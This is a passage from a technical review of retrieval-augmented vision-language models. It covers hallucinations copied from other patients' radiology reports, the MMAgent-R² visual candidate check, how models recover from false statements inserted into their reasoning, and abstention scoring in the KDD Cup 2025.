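In an invented example with a = 0.2 and the noise term left out, suppose "green" scores 13.5 for the photo and 13.0 for the similar pictures, while "grey" scores 13.3 and 8.0. The new scores are

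green: 13.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 13.6

grey: 13.3 + 0.2 × 5.3 = 14.4,

so the model writes "grey".

The evidence that similar images share hallucinations is fairly weak. Yang and colleagues asked LLaVA-Next 100 questions about images and sampled 20 answers for each image. About 75% of the questions produced at least one wrong answer, and for 69% of those, at least one wrong answer also appeared among the answers for similar images. This overlap can easily occur by chance when a question has few plausible answers, such as "left" and "right", and the researchers did not repeat the test with unrelated images.

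A test on captions for traffic scenes does include that comparison, using CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with reference captions. LLaVA-Next scored 25.0 normally, 26.2 with random pictures, and 28.0 with similar ones, so similarity accounted for more than half of the gain. When Yang and colleagues added the similar pictures' scores instead of subtracting them, the CIDEr score fell to 20.3. On captions for counterintuitive images, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score from 67.9 to 75.5, while an earlier method that used only the noisy copy reached 69.1.

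The POPE results are less relevant to similar photos because, for yes-or-no questions such as POPE's, the system looks for pictures that match the words of the question rather than the photo. LLaVA-Next's average accuracy on POPE rose from 83.6% to 85.6%, but the earlier method, which used only the noisy copy, reached 85.4%.

Retrieval contrastive decoding made LLaVA-Next take about 50% longer to answer, even when it processed the images together. Yang and colleagues tested only three models, LLaVA-Next, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, all much older than those in use in December 2026. The method also requires the model's scores for each word, which developers usually can't get in full from commercial models.

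Its main limit is that it can correct only errors in what the model sees. The similar pictures never appear in the same prompt as the photo, so the model can't mistake their contents for facts about the photo, but it can't learn anything from them either. The method might stop a model from adding a bell tower to its description of the traveller's church, but it could not supply the year the church was built.

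## Medical scans interpreted with other patients' reports

A new chest X-ray has no existing report for a search to find, unlike a photo of a church, where a better search may find an article about that church. Apart from earlier scans of the same patient, everything retrieved from a hospital archive is about someone else. Other patients' scans and reports can help a model recognise a collapsed lung and describe it as a radiologist would, but they can't show whether this patient has one.

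Such a search is also hard to grade. *HeteroRAG* (2025) points out that medical questions about images rarely come with a document labelled as correct, so measures such as recall@k can't be used. Researchers can instead ask whether the retrieved scans look similar, but radiologists may disagree. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, one radiologist rated 76.4% of the retrieved chest scans as clearly similar to the original, and another 53.2%. Similarity also depends on the purpose. A single embedding mixes a lesion's shape with its change over time, but *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image search in radiology, explains that shape matters most for a diagnosis and change over time matters most for judging a treatment.

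### Findings copied from other patients

In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does with other patients' reports. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model with no special training in radiology, to write reports on 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. For each X-ray, BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style encoder for medical images, found the three closest reports among 400 other studies, none from the same patient. A labelling program then compared the conditions in the model's report with those in the radiologist's.

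The score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported conditions that are right) with recall (here, the share of conditions present that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Idoko and colleagues found that retrieving other patients' reports raised the model's F1 from 0.201 to 0.402, but supplying reports that shared no condition with the scan lowered it to 0.043. Ordinary retrieval also introduced errors despite the higher F1, with 76% of the model's reports containing a condition that appeared in the retrieved reports but not in the radiologist's. Coincidence explains little of this, because only 18% of the reports the model wrote without retrieval contained a condition found in those same retrieved reports but not in the radiologist's.

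The model often copied whole phrases from other patients' reports. With ordinary retrieval, 95% of its reports repeated at least eight consecutive words that appeared in another patient's report but not in the radiologist's report on the same scan. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent".

For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no listed condition, the system retrieved at least one abnormal case. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to embeddings that reflect anatomy and imaging technique more than disease. The archive's contents may matter as much. If 72% of its cases were abnormal, as in the test set, three reports drawn at random would include at least one abnormal case about 98% of the time.

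A similarity threshold would not have helped. The researchers sorted the X-rays into quarters by how similar their closest match was. From the least similar quarter to the most similar, the share of the model's reports that included an unsupported condition from the evidence was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. Filtering by diagnosis worked better. When the researchers kept only retrieved reports whose conditions overlapped enough with those in the radiologist's report, unsupported conditions in the evidence fell from 2.18 to 0.84 per X-ray, and the evidence still covered 60% of the conditions present. But this filter requires the diagnosis in advance. When the model's own unaided report replaced the radiologist's, coverage fell to 16%.

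*MARCH* (2026) describes a system for CT reports that predicts 18 abnormalities from the scan and looks for reports with a similar profile. *AR-RRG* (2026) instead proposes retrieving by anatomical region, because another patient's whole report also brings in findings from regions where the two patients differ.

### Asking about one finding at a time

*Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces Visual RAG, which gives the model other patients' scans as well as their reports so that it can compare them with the new scan. Visual RAG uses BiomedCLIP to find the five images most similar to the new scan. The prompt presents each one with its report, then shows the new scan and asks a yes-or-no question about whether the patient has a particular condition. Llama-2 7B generated the answer key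 from the new scan's report, so the key may contain mistakes.

The tests of RadFM, a medical model that can take several images at once, used 9,411 questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 21,653 about images from MultiCaRe, a varied collection taken from published case reports.

| Evidence | X-rays: precision | Recall | Reported F1 | MultiCaRe: precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
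| None | 0.921 | 0.206 | 0.381 | 0.972 | 0.290 | 0.432 |
| Reports only | 0.760 | 0.943 | 0.711 | 0.961 | 0.915 | 0.901 |
| Images and reports | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.721 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.920 |
| Images and reports, after extra training | 0.790 | 0.921 | 0.751 | 0.961 | 0.999 | 0.940 |

On the X-rays, the precision and recall figures imply that for every 100 conditions present, RadFM without retrieval found about 21 and hallucinated 2 others. With Visual RAG, it found 92 and hallucinated 27.

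Most of the change came from the reports. Adding the images raised F1 on the X-rays only from 0.711 to 0.721, and that gain is uncertain because the reported F1 scores don't match the reported precision and recall. Recalculated from those with the usual formula, F1 would be slightly lower with images and reports (0.838) than with reports alone (0.842). On MultiCaRe, the recalculated F1 is still higher with images (0.956) than without them (0.937).

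Another problem with the MultiCaRe scores is that a model that always answered yes would match the trained RadFM's precision and recall if about 96% of the correct answers were yes. Chu and colleagues say that rare conditions appeared almost entirely in questions whose correct answer was yes. In a separate test on rare conditions, with equal numbers of yes and no answers, Visual RAG still had the highest F1.

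The extra training taught RadFM to match a report to one of several images, to describe one chosen image, and to answer questions with retrieved cases in the prompt. Chu and colleagues also corrected full reports by having Llama 3.1 70B rewrite each draft to agree with the yes-or-no answers. This raised the simplest version of RadGraph-F1, a measure of agreement with the radiologist on clinical details, from 0.163 to 0.194.

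### When the collection doesn't fit the questions

In a preliminary study, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (*MKG-RAG-BENCH*, 2026) found that retrieval made medical answers worse. They gave vision-language models facts from MedMKG, a knowledge graph that links MIMIC-CXR images to medical concepts, and asked them questions from two established sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On both sets, every kind of retrieval lowered the BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Searches that used images lowered the score less than searches by text alone.

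They don't name the models or say how large the drop was. BLEU is also a poor measure of hallucination, since a correct answer can score lower for being wordier than the reference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph lacked the facts these questions required and supplied irrelevant ones. Visual RAG seems to have had an easier task because its evidence and questions came from the same collection. The main MKG-RAG-Bench test supports this explanation, since its questions come from the graph and retrieval mostly helped. GPT-5 gave exactly correct answers to 1.3% of the medical questions without retrieval and 16.9% with the best search method.

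For medical questions with an image, though, the best result was only 8.1%. The search was a large part of the difficulty. When it combined image and text, its top five results contained an average of 65.5% of the right facts for general questions with an image, but 4.3% for medical ones. The search used an ordinary CLIP encoder, and a medical encoder might do better.

### Choosing how many reports to use

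Plain retrieval can lower accuracy even when the archive suits the questions. In *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-Med-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter medical model, on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 wrote from patients' reports. The questions cover two X-ray collections, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, and one eye-image collection, Harvard-FairVLMed. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Method | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
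|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.2 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Retrieval with a chosen number of reports | 78.6 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| Plain retrieval after training | 84.1 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| Both | 87.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |

RULE chooses the number of reports, k, with a statistical test. For each candidate k, the researchers measure the error rate r on n questions set aside for this purpose. They accept k only if so low a rate would be very unlikely when the true rate was above a chosen limit α. One bound on that probability, for r below α, is

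p = exp(−n × h), where h = r log(r/α) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − α)).

In an invented example with an error limit of 25%, 200 wrong answers to 1,000 questions give a p of about 0.0009. If the researchers try ten values of k and accept a 10% risk of approving any whose true error rate is above the limit, p must be at most 0.1/10 = 0.01, so this k passes. It would fail with 230 wrong answers.

The guarantee covers the average error on similar questions, not the answer for any one patient. In practice, Xia and colleagues chose the k that gave the fewest errors on each dataset's validation questions. On MIMIC-CXR, this undid the harm from plain retrieval but scored less than a point higher than using no retrieval.

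Their follow-up, *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), varies the number of reports from scan to scan by cutting the list of results where similarity drops sharply. If Sᵢ is the similarity of result i, the list ends at result i when log(Sᵢ/Sᵢ₊₁) exceeds a threshold. With invented scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.55 and a threshold of 0.2, the system keeps three reports, because log(0.79/0.55) = 0.36. Idoko and colleagues found that similarity did not predict harm, which is a reason to doubt this rule. However, MMed-RAG uses encoders trained separately for radiology, eye images and microscope slides, and their scores may be more informative.

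### Training on answers that retrieval spoiled

The last two rows of the table involve training the model against over-reliance on the reports. Of the four outcomes of retrieval described in the previous section, RULE uses the harmful one. Each such question becomes a preference pair, with the right answer preferred and the spoiled answer rejected. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

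L = −log σ(β [log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l))]),

where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, P₀ the model's probability before training and P its current probability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the right answer, "no", starts at 0.3 and the spoiled answer, "yes", at 0.7. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.25.

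Before training, over-reliance accounted for 47.4% of the wrong answers on IU-Xray and FairVLMed and 58.7% on MIMIC-CXR. If these shares apply to the plain retrieval runs in the table, retrieval made about 19% of all answers on MIMIC-CXR wrong that had been right, and corrected about 11%.

MMed-RAG adds two more kinds of pair. One teaches the model to use good evidence, using questions that it got wrong without the reports and right with them. The other discourages the model from giving the right answer when it has the retrieved report but an unrelated scan, since it can't have got that answer from the scan. The full system scored 89.5% on IU-Xray, 87.9% on FairVLMed and 83.6% on MIMIC-CXR, close to RULE on all three.

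These gains may have little to do with learning when to distrust a report. When LLaVA-Med was trained on only one kind of pair, its average score on IU-Xray rose from 69.0 to 80.2, 80.3 or 81.3, depending on the kind. The gains are almost equal, although one kind of pair encourages the model to follow reports and another encourages it to resist them. Practice on the dataset's questions could explain much of the improvement. Training a version on the same questions without any reports would have tested this explanation.

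A simpler change, having LLaVA-Med choose the most likely word at each step without retrieval, also improved accuracy. *RULE* reports a score of 82.5% on MIMIC-CXR for this approach, 1.4 points below the full method. *MMed-RAG* reports 78.3%, because the two papers give the same pair of scores but swap which dataset each belongs to.

### Swapping the scan

To test whether models copy retrieved reports, Xia and colleagues replaced eye images from FairVLMed with very noisy images that had a different correct answer. Without retrieval, LLaVA-Med no longer gave the answer for the original image. When they added reports retrieved for the original image, LLaVA-Med gave that answer again in 55.1% of these cases. The rate was 60.2% for Med-Flamingo, 56.8% for miniGPT-Med and 12.5% for GPT-4o. MMed-RAG's training reduced LLaVA-Med's rate to 28.2%.

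The yes-or-no format makes these rates hard to interpret. If a model's first answer differs from the original's, any change will produce a match, whatever the reason. A model that guessed again at random would score 50%. A comparison using an unrelated report would have shown how many changes came from the report's content. Relying on the text can also be reasonable when the image is badly degraded, although a medical system should then report that the scan is unreadable.

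Xia and colleagues also report that over-reliance fell from 43.3% to 8.4%. The exact meaning of this rate is unclear because they define it first as the share of originally correct answers that retrieval made wrong, and later as a share of errors.

### Later studies and tests with clinicians

*Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that the number of reports matters. Its system did best with ten reports, while five covered too little and twenty added too much noise.

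The best way to search depends on the dataset. *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations* (2026) compares searching by text alone with searching by image alone on RULE's three datasets. Image search led to more accurate answers on IU-Xray (86.8% against 78.5%), but text search did better on MIMIC-CXR (81.9% against 73.3%) and FairVLMed (70.5% against 49.9%).

Retrieval also still worsens the answers of some newer models. *PetQA* (2026), a veterinary benchmark, reports that retrieval made answers to questions with images more factual for 8 of 11 models. Factuality fell most for Gemma-3-12B. In one example, irrelevant text led a model to ignore the image and give the wrong diagnosis. No published study seems to have repeated the swapped-scan test with a newer medical model.

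No published test seems to have given clinicians a vision-language model that retrieves other patients' reports. The nearest evidence comes from search tools that show similar scans to a doctor, who then makes the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed lung disease on 50 CT scans. Their accuracy rose from 18%, 28% and 44% without help to 84%, 82% and 90% with the tool. The tool also included a textbook and let them narrow the results by clinical features, so similar scans may not explain the whole gain.

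Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, found a much smaller effect. Two trainee radiologists read the same 14 scans without the tool and, six weeks later, with it. Together they gave 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 without the tool and 13 with it. One improved from 5 to 8, which could easily be chance, and the other stayed at 5. The abstract's figure of 53.6% accuracy with the tool comes from a different set of scans. The tool doesn't consider normal cases, so a healthy lung can match only diseased ones.

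## Comparing the photo with each candidate and rejecting mismatches: MMAgent-R²

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMAgent-R²*, train a vision-language model to compare the query photo with pictures from retrieved encyclopedia entries. The model then either names the entity that matches or rejects all the candidates and requests more.

MMAgent-R² addresses two weaknesses of earlier systems. Most of them rerank text passages, which are a poor guide for telling look-alikes apart, and they work from a fixed list of candidates. If the right article is not among the first 20 results, reranking can't add it, and the model has to answer from articles about other things.

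### One batch at a time

Zhang and colleagues built two versions of MMAgent-R², one from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one from Qwen3-VL-8B. A typical run goes as follows:

1. The model calls an image search, which returns the five closest entries in the collection, each with a picture and the entity's name.
2. It describes the main visual features of the query photo and compares each of the five pictures with it.
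3. If one matches, the model outputs that entity's name. Otherwise it rejects the batch and receives the next five. It can do this twice, so it sees at most 15 candidates.
4. It writes one or more text queries, and a second search returns the three closest passages for each.
5. It answers in a word or short phrase.

The model can depart from this order, for instance by answering from parametric knowledge, but it has to finish within eight turns.

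Suppose the collection does have an article on the traveller's village church, illustrated with the old photograph taken from behind in snow, and this picture ranks seventh. The first batch contains five other wooden churches, with the larger one two valleys away ranked first. The model finds that the church in the query photo has a single-tiered roof, while the larger church has three tiers. It finds similar differences in the other four and rejects the batch. The second batch includes the snowy picture. If the model recognises the church from behind, it outputs the name, searches for the construction date and gives the right year, whereas an ordinary system would have answered "1764".

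In the original example, the village church has no article, so the model should reject the first two batches and find no match in the third. By then it has used up its rejections, and the software prompts it to "select the best matching entity from the current candidates". If it complies, it names another church and probably gives that church's date. The instructions don't include "I don't know" as a possible reply.

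### Rewarding each check

Zhang and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning. The model makes eight complete attempts at each question, and each attempt receives a total reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions from attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

A correct final answer earns 1, and there is a further reward for using the required format. Each check of a batch also has its own reward:

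- 1 for naming the right entity
- δ for rejecting a batch that doesn't contain the right entity
- 0 for anything else, such as naming a look-alike or rejecting a batch that contains the right entity.

The main experiments use δ = 0.2. Excluding the format reward, an attempt that correctly rejects one batch, names the right entity in the next and answers correctly earns 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2, while one that names a look-alike and gives the look-alike's date earns 0.

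The small δ affects how sure the model must be before it names a candidate. Suppose one candidate has probability p of being right, and that if it is wrong, the batch doesn't contain the right entity. Naming it has an expected reward of p, while rejecting the batch has an expected reward of 0.2(1 − p). On these rewards alone, naming is better when p is above one sixth. But rejection also lets the model try again. If it had an 80% chance of naming the right entity later, rejection would be worth (1 − p)(0.2 + 0.8), and the threshold would rise to one half.

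The choice of training questions probably matters more for the traveller. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions for which the right entity was among the 15 candidates the model could reach. In training, the third batch therefore always contained the right entity if the first two didn't, and the model never practised the case in which all three lack it. The test questions include such cases, and on Encyclopedic-VQA they are the majority.

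Adding the rewards together also hides which part of an attempt was right. An attempt that names the right entity but answers wrongly earns 1, the same as one that names a look-alike and happens to answer correctly. *VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a related system, EVisRAG. The model first writes down the evidence it finds in each retrieved image, or notes that an image contains nothing relevant, and only then reasons towards an answer. The reward for good evidence applies only to the recorded evidence, and the reward for a correct answer applies only to the reasoning and the answer. EVisRAG was about 19% more accurate on average than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. However, its images are charts, slides and document pages, so this result doesn't show whether the method helps with look-alikes.

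### Results on three benchmarks

The table shows percentage accuracy for both versions and for the best competitor in each of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. Single-hop questions require one fact about the entity in the photo, while MMhops questions require three or four steps of reasoning. MMhops includes bridging questions, which start from one photo, and comparison questions, which can involve several.

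| Benchmark | Best competitor | MMAgent-R² (7B) | MMAgent-R² (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 47.2 (ReAG) | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, all questions | 47.0 (ReAG) | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, single-hop | 53.7 (QKVQA) | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| MMhops, bridging | 54.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| MMhops, comparison | 29.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 34.9 | 39.8 |

MMAgent-R²'s 7.2-point gain over ReAG on Encyclopedic-VQA probably overstates its lead over earlier systems. QKVQA has no score for the full set, but on single-hop questions it beat ReAG by almost nine points and trails MMAgent-R² by only 2.2. The comparison also omits OMGM, which scored 50.2% on the full set in tests by Xu and colleagues, 4.0 points below MMAgent-R².

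On MMhops, MMAgent-R² beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.2 points on bridging questions and 10.4 on comparison questions, but Zhang and colleagues had trained their model on 17,000 MMhops examples. MMhops-R1, an earlier search agent built from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is a closer comparison. It doesn't check candidates visually, and it scored 51.4% on bridging questions and 22.0% on comparison questions. The 7B version of MMAgent-R² scored 14.5 and 12.9 points higher. This is good evidence that the newer system handles long chains of reasoning better, though the two differ in more than the visual check.

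A more direct test of the method is how often it identifies the right entity. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the first search result was right for only 15.4% of the questions, while the 8B version of MMAgent-R² named the right entity for 29.5%. The right entity was among the 15 reachable candidates for 37.8% of the questions, and every candidate was wrong for the other 62.2%. The model thus found the right entity in about 78% of the cases where it could. On InfoSeek, which uses a collection of 100,000 articles instead of two million, the 7B version raised correct identification from 53.7% to 63.6%, out of a possible 80.2%.

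The system answered 54.2% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly but identified the entity in only 29.5%, so it answered at least 24.7% of all questions correctly without identifying the entity. Parametric knowledge could explain many of these answers, because Qwen3-VL-8B answered 20.5% of questions correctly with no search. The text search may also find the right article even when the image check fails, and a look-alike can share the fact in question, as in the horehound example. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore only roughly measures how well the system tells entities apart.

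Zhang and colleagues don't report abstentions. If the 8B version answered every question, it was wrong on 45.8% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions, and its truthfulness score is only 8.4.

### What rejection adds

To measure the two parts of the check separately, Zhang and colleagues trained smaller versions of the 8B system on 26,000 InfoSeek questions.

| Version | Right entity (%) | Right answer (%) |
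|---|---|---|
| Uses the first search result | 53.7 | 40.2 |
| Compares pictures but can't reject a batch | 57.5 | 44.3 |
| Compares pictures and can reject | 58.6 | 45.5 |

Comparing the pictures produced most of the gain. Rejecting mismatches added only 1.2 points of accuracy on InfoSeek, partly because the right article is usually near the top of the results there, which leaves little to improve. Rejection might help more on Encyclopedic-VQA, where the first search is much weaker, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

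Accuracy rose from 45.0% with a limit of one rejection to 45.5% with two, then fell to 44.8% with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra pictures, which lengthen the input and make reasoning harder. Changing δ had a similarly small effect. Accuracy was 44.9% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 0.3. At the higher value, the model rejected more batches, some unnecessarily.

MMAgent-R² doesn't report how often a rejected batch contained the right entity, but a rough estimate is possible. With a limit of one rejection, the model made 0.46 rejections per question, so it rejected the first batch for 46% of questions, assuming the average excludes attempts to reject beyond the limit. Ma and colleagues, who searched a collection of the same size with the same image encoder, found the right article in the first five results for 68.6% of InfoSeek questions. If the same was true here, only 31.4%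 of first batches lacked the right article. The model would then have wrongly rejected the first batch for at least 14.6% of questions, which is about a third of its rejections. The two searches differed slightly, but the one in MMAgent-R² ranked the right article first more often, so its first batches probably lacked the right article even less often.

A wrong rejection is hard to undo because the model is supposed to choose from the current batch. It might name a look-alike from the next five pictures instead.

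The extra pictures also add processing to each question. At the default setting, the model made an average of 0.59 rejections per question on InfoSeek, so it examined about 8 candidate pictures per question (1.59 batches of five). The number is probably higher on Encyclopedic-VQA, where more batches lack the right entity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the overhead but give no figures for processing or response time.

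### Choosing by name instead of by picture

Ma and colleagues obtained similar gains without showing the model any candidate pictures. Their system, IBA, gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, the query photo and the names and similarity scores of 20 retrieved entities, then asks it to choose the most likely one. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A model that can't name a plant unaided may still pick the right name when offered "Lapsana communis" and "Crepis tectorum".

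This raised the share of questions with the right entity in first place from 45.6% to 58.4% on InfoSeek and from 13.4% to 35.5% on Encyclopedic-VQA. The higher shares are 75% and 73% of what a perfect choice from the 20 names would achieve. The 7B version of MMAgent-R², built from the same model, reached 79% and 76% of the maximum possible with its 15 candidates.

The comparison is approximate because the two systems searched differently and used different sets of Encyclopedic-VQA questions. Still, it suggests that much of MMAgent-R²'s success may come from the names that accompany the pictures. Running it once with the names hidden and once with the pictures hidden would test this. The distinction matters for obscure subjects. A model can choose a plant by its Latin name only if it learned in training what that plant looks like. It has probably never encountered the name of a village church,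 but a picture could still help it choose the right one.

Xu and colleagues improved the first search instead. Their method, KBMR, replaces the CLIP-style encoder with one made from a vision-language model. During training, a second model judges whether a query and a candidate refer to the same entity. Its scores for "Yes" and "No" give a weight

w = σ((z_yes − z_no) / γ),

where σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and γ controls how sharply the weights separate. With γ = 1, a "Yes" score two points above the "No" score gives a weight of 0.88, and one two points below gives 0.12. The encoder learns to bring its similarities into line with these weights, using candidates that CLIP finds similar but the second model considers different. A church two valleys away would be a useful training example of this kind.

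KBMR raised OMGM's accuracy from 50.2% to 54.7% on Encyclopedic-VQA and from 43.5% to 50.8% on InfoSeek, slightly above the best results for MMAgent-R². Judging whether two things are the same entity therefore seems to help about as much when training the search as when answering questions. It also takes less computation per question, since the second model isn't needed after training. The two approaches could work together, with a better search retrieving the right entity more often and a visual check selecting it.

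### How well models check claims against a photo

MMAgent-R² describes the query photo in writing before it compares any pictures. If it mistakenly writes that the village church has a three-tiered roof, the larger church looks like an excellent match. The model could correct itself by looking at the photo again. *Seeing Is Not Checking* found that models often follow a false statement inserted into their own reasoning, and it also measured how often they recover from one.

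The experiment covered ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. On questions about everyday scenes that they could answer without the false statement, the models recovered 50% of the time on average. Gemma-4-26B did best at 84% and ERNIE-4.5-VL worst at 16%. When the researchers replaced the image with a written description that contained the correct fact, the average rose to 86%. On questions that each model could answer from both kinds of evidence, the difference between image and text was 35.5 percentage points. This difference was much smaller for charts (9.2 points) and for mathematics problems shown as images (8.6 points).

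*Seeing Is Not Checking* also suggests that poor visual perception is not the main cause. Even on scene questions that a model answered with more than 99% confidence without the false statement, average recovery was only 47.5%. Models that adopted the false statement still attended to the relevant object, but their reasoning almost never expressed doubt about the statement. A false sentence that began "Looking at the image" was even harder to overcome. This is a concern for a system whose model describes the image in writing before it decides.

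Replacing pictures with text would not solve the problem for look-alikes, because an ordinary caption may leave out the detail the model has to check. The descriptions in the experiment always included it.

Prompting the models with the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement raised recovery on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model. But the same sentence also made models doubt true statements. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B kept only 79.6% of its correct answers when the inserted statement was true. In MMAgent-R², such excessive doubt would cause the system to reject candidates that match the photo.

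Training worked better. The researchers trained InternVL3.5-8B on examples in which a model checks a false statement against the image and corrects it. Its recovery across all three kinds of question rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, compared with 69.6% after training on the same questions with true statements. For MiMo-VL-7B, recovery rose from 70.3% to 85.2%, while the comparison training lowered it to 58.8%. Both models kept more than 93% of their correct answers when the statement was true. These results support training MMAgent-R² on its checks instead of relying on instructions. However, the experiment tested single facts such as a colour or a material, and deciding whether two photos from different angles show the same building may be harder.

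Newer models still make perceptual errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, a task similar to counting the tiers of a roof. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so the 73% figure applies only to errors on this test.

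Perception was also the largest source of failure in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures. It accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models, while 41% came from errors in inferring things the picture doesn't show directly. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Asking a second model to confirm a match may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it would if the two models' errors were independent.

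A stronger model is not necessarily better at the comparison a photo requires. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but Qwen 3.8 Max was better at perceiving colour. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, the eight models tested all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 questions in all three runs. Neither this benchmark nor the other two measures how often a model accepts a look-alike as the subject of a photo.

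### When the answer is under a different picture

A system that used only articles whose pictures matched the photo would fail on questions like those in RETINA, even if it compared the pictures perfectly. In one example, Lee and colleagues pair a photo of a lake with a question about a nearby Roman fort.

MMAgent-R² is less strict because its visual check determines what the photo shows, but its text search still covers the whole collection. After naming the lake, the model can search for Roman forts near it and read the fort's article, regardless of the picture that accompanies it. The high scores on the MMhops bridging questions suggest it can often follow such links.

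The approach depends on the lake having its own entry with a recognisable picture. If it doesn't, the model may use up its allowed rejections and have to name a different lake, and it would then search for a fort starting from the wrong lake. Zhang and colleagues did not test MMAgent-R² on RETINA, so how often this happens is unknown.

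## Checking the answer and abstaining: entries to the KDD Cup 2025

Once MMAgent-R² has used up its rejections, it has to name a candidate even if none matches the photo. In the KDD Cup 2025, which Meta ran on CRAG-MM, teams had a strong reason to let their systems decline to answer, because the scoring subtracted as much for a wrong answer as it added for a right one.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

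p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). With the contest's c = 1, the threshold is one half. If someone asks whether a snack contains nuts, an error might cost four times what a right answer gains. With c = 4, the threshold rises to 4/5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points in the contest, but 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points when c = 4.

To apply this rule, a system has to estimate p, and look-alikes can make the estimate far too high. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the model has read the date 1764 correctly, but only a 30% chance that the article is about the traveller's church. If we ignore answers that are right by coincidence, p is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29, and the model should abstain. With a check that measures only how clearly the article supports the date, the estimate would be 0.95 and the model would answer.

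### What the leading entries gave up

Teams could use only Llama models that fit on one graphics processor. The entries described here all answered with Llama 3.2 11B Vision, released in 2024. One task allowed only image search, another added web search, and a third consisted of conversations. An automatic grader ranked the entries, then human judges regraded the top ones to decide the final places.

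In *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the automatic results for the leading teams, including their own, BlackPearl. The table combines these with the final scores Meta announced for the top three teams in each task. Rates are in per cent, and both scores are truthfulness scores multiplied by 100.

| Task | Team | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Automatic score | Final score |
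|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | Dianping-Trust-Safety | 18.1 | 71.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 12.8 |
| | DB3 | 12.6 | 80.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| | y3h2 | 8.8 | 86.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 | – |
| Image and web search | Team_NVIDIA | 15.1 | 77.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 23.3 |
| | DB3 | 21.8 | 68.8 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| Conversations | DB3 | 31.9 | 53.3 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 36.8 |
| | BlackPearl | 26.9 | 63.8 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 30.9 |
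| | Dianping-Trust-Safety | 20.8 | 70.6 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 29.7 |

BlackPearl attributes the higher final scores to judges accepting answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation. Even if the judges had accepted every one of Team_NVIDIA's wrong answers, its score would have risen only to 22.6, so the final marking must have differed in some other way too.

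Wang and colleagues compare a "winning team's" system with plain retrieval on a Llama model of the same size. On single questions, the winning system was wrong 9.6% of the time and plain retrieval 43.9%. The winning system also abstained more often (61.2% versus 20.8%) and was right less often (29.3% versus 35.3%). Its truthfulness score was 19.7, compared with −8.6 for plain retrieval. The 28-point gap is approximate because the two were scored on different test sets, and the winner's included two subject areas absent from the public data.

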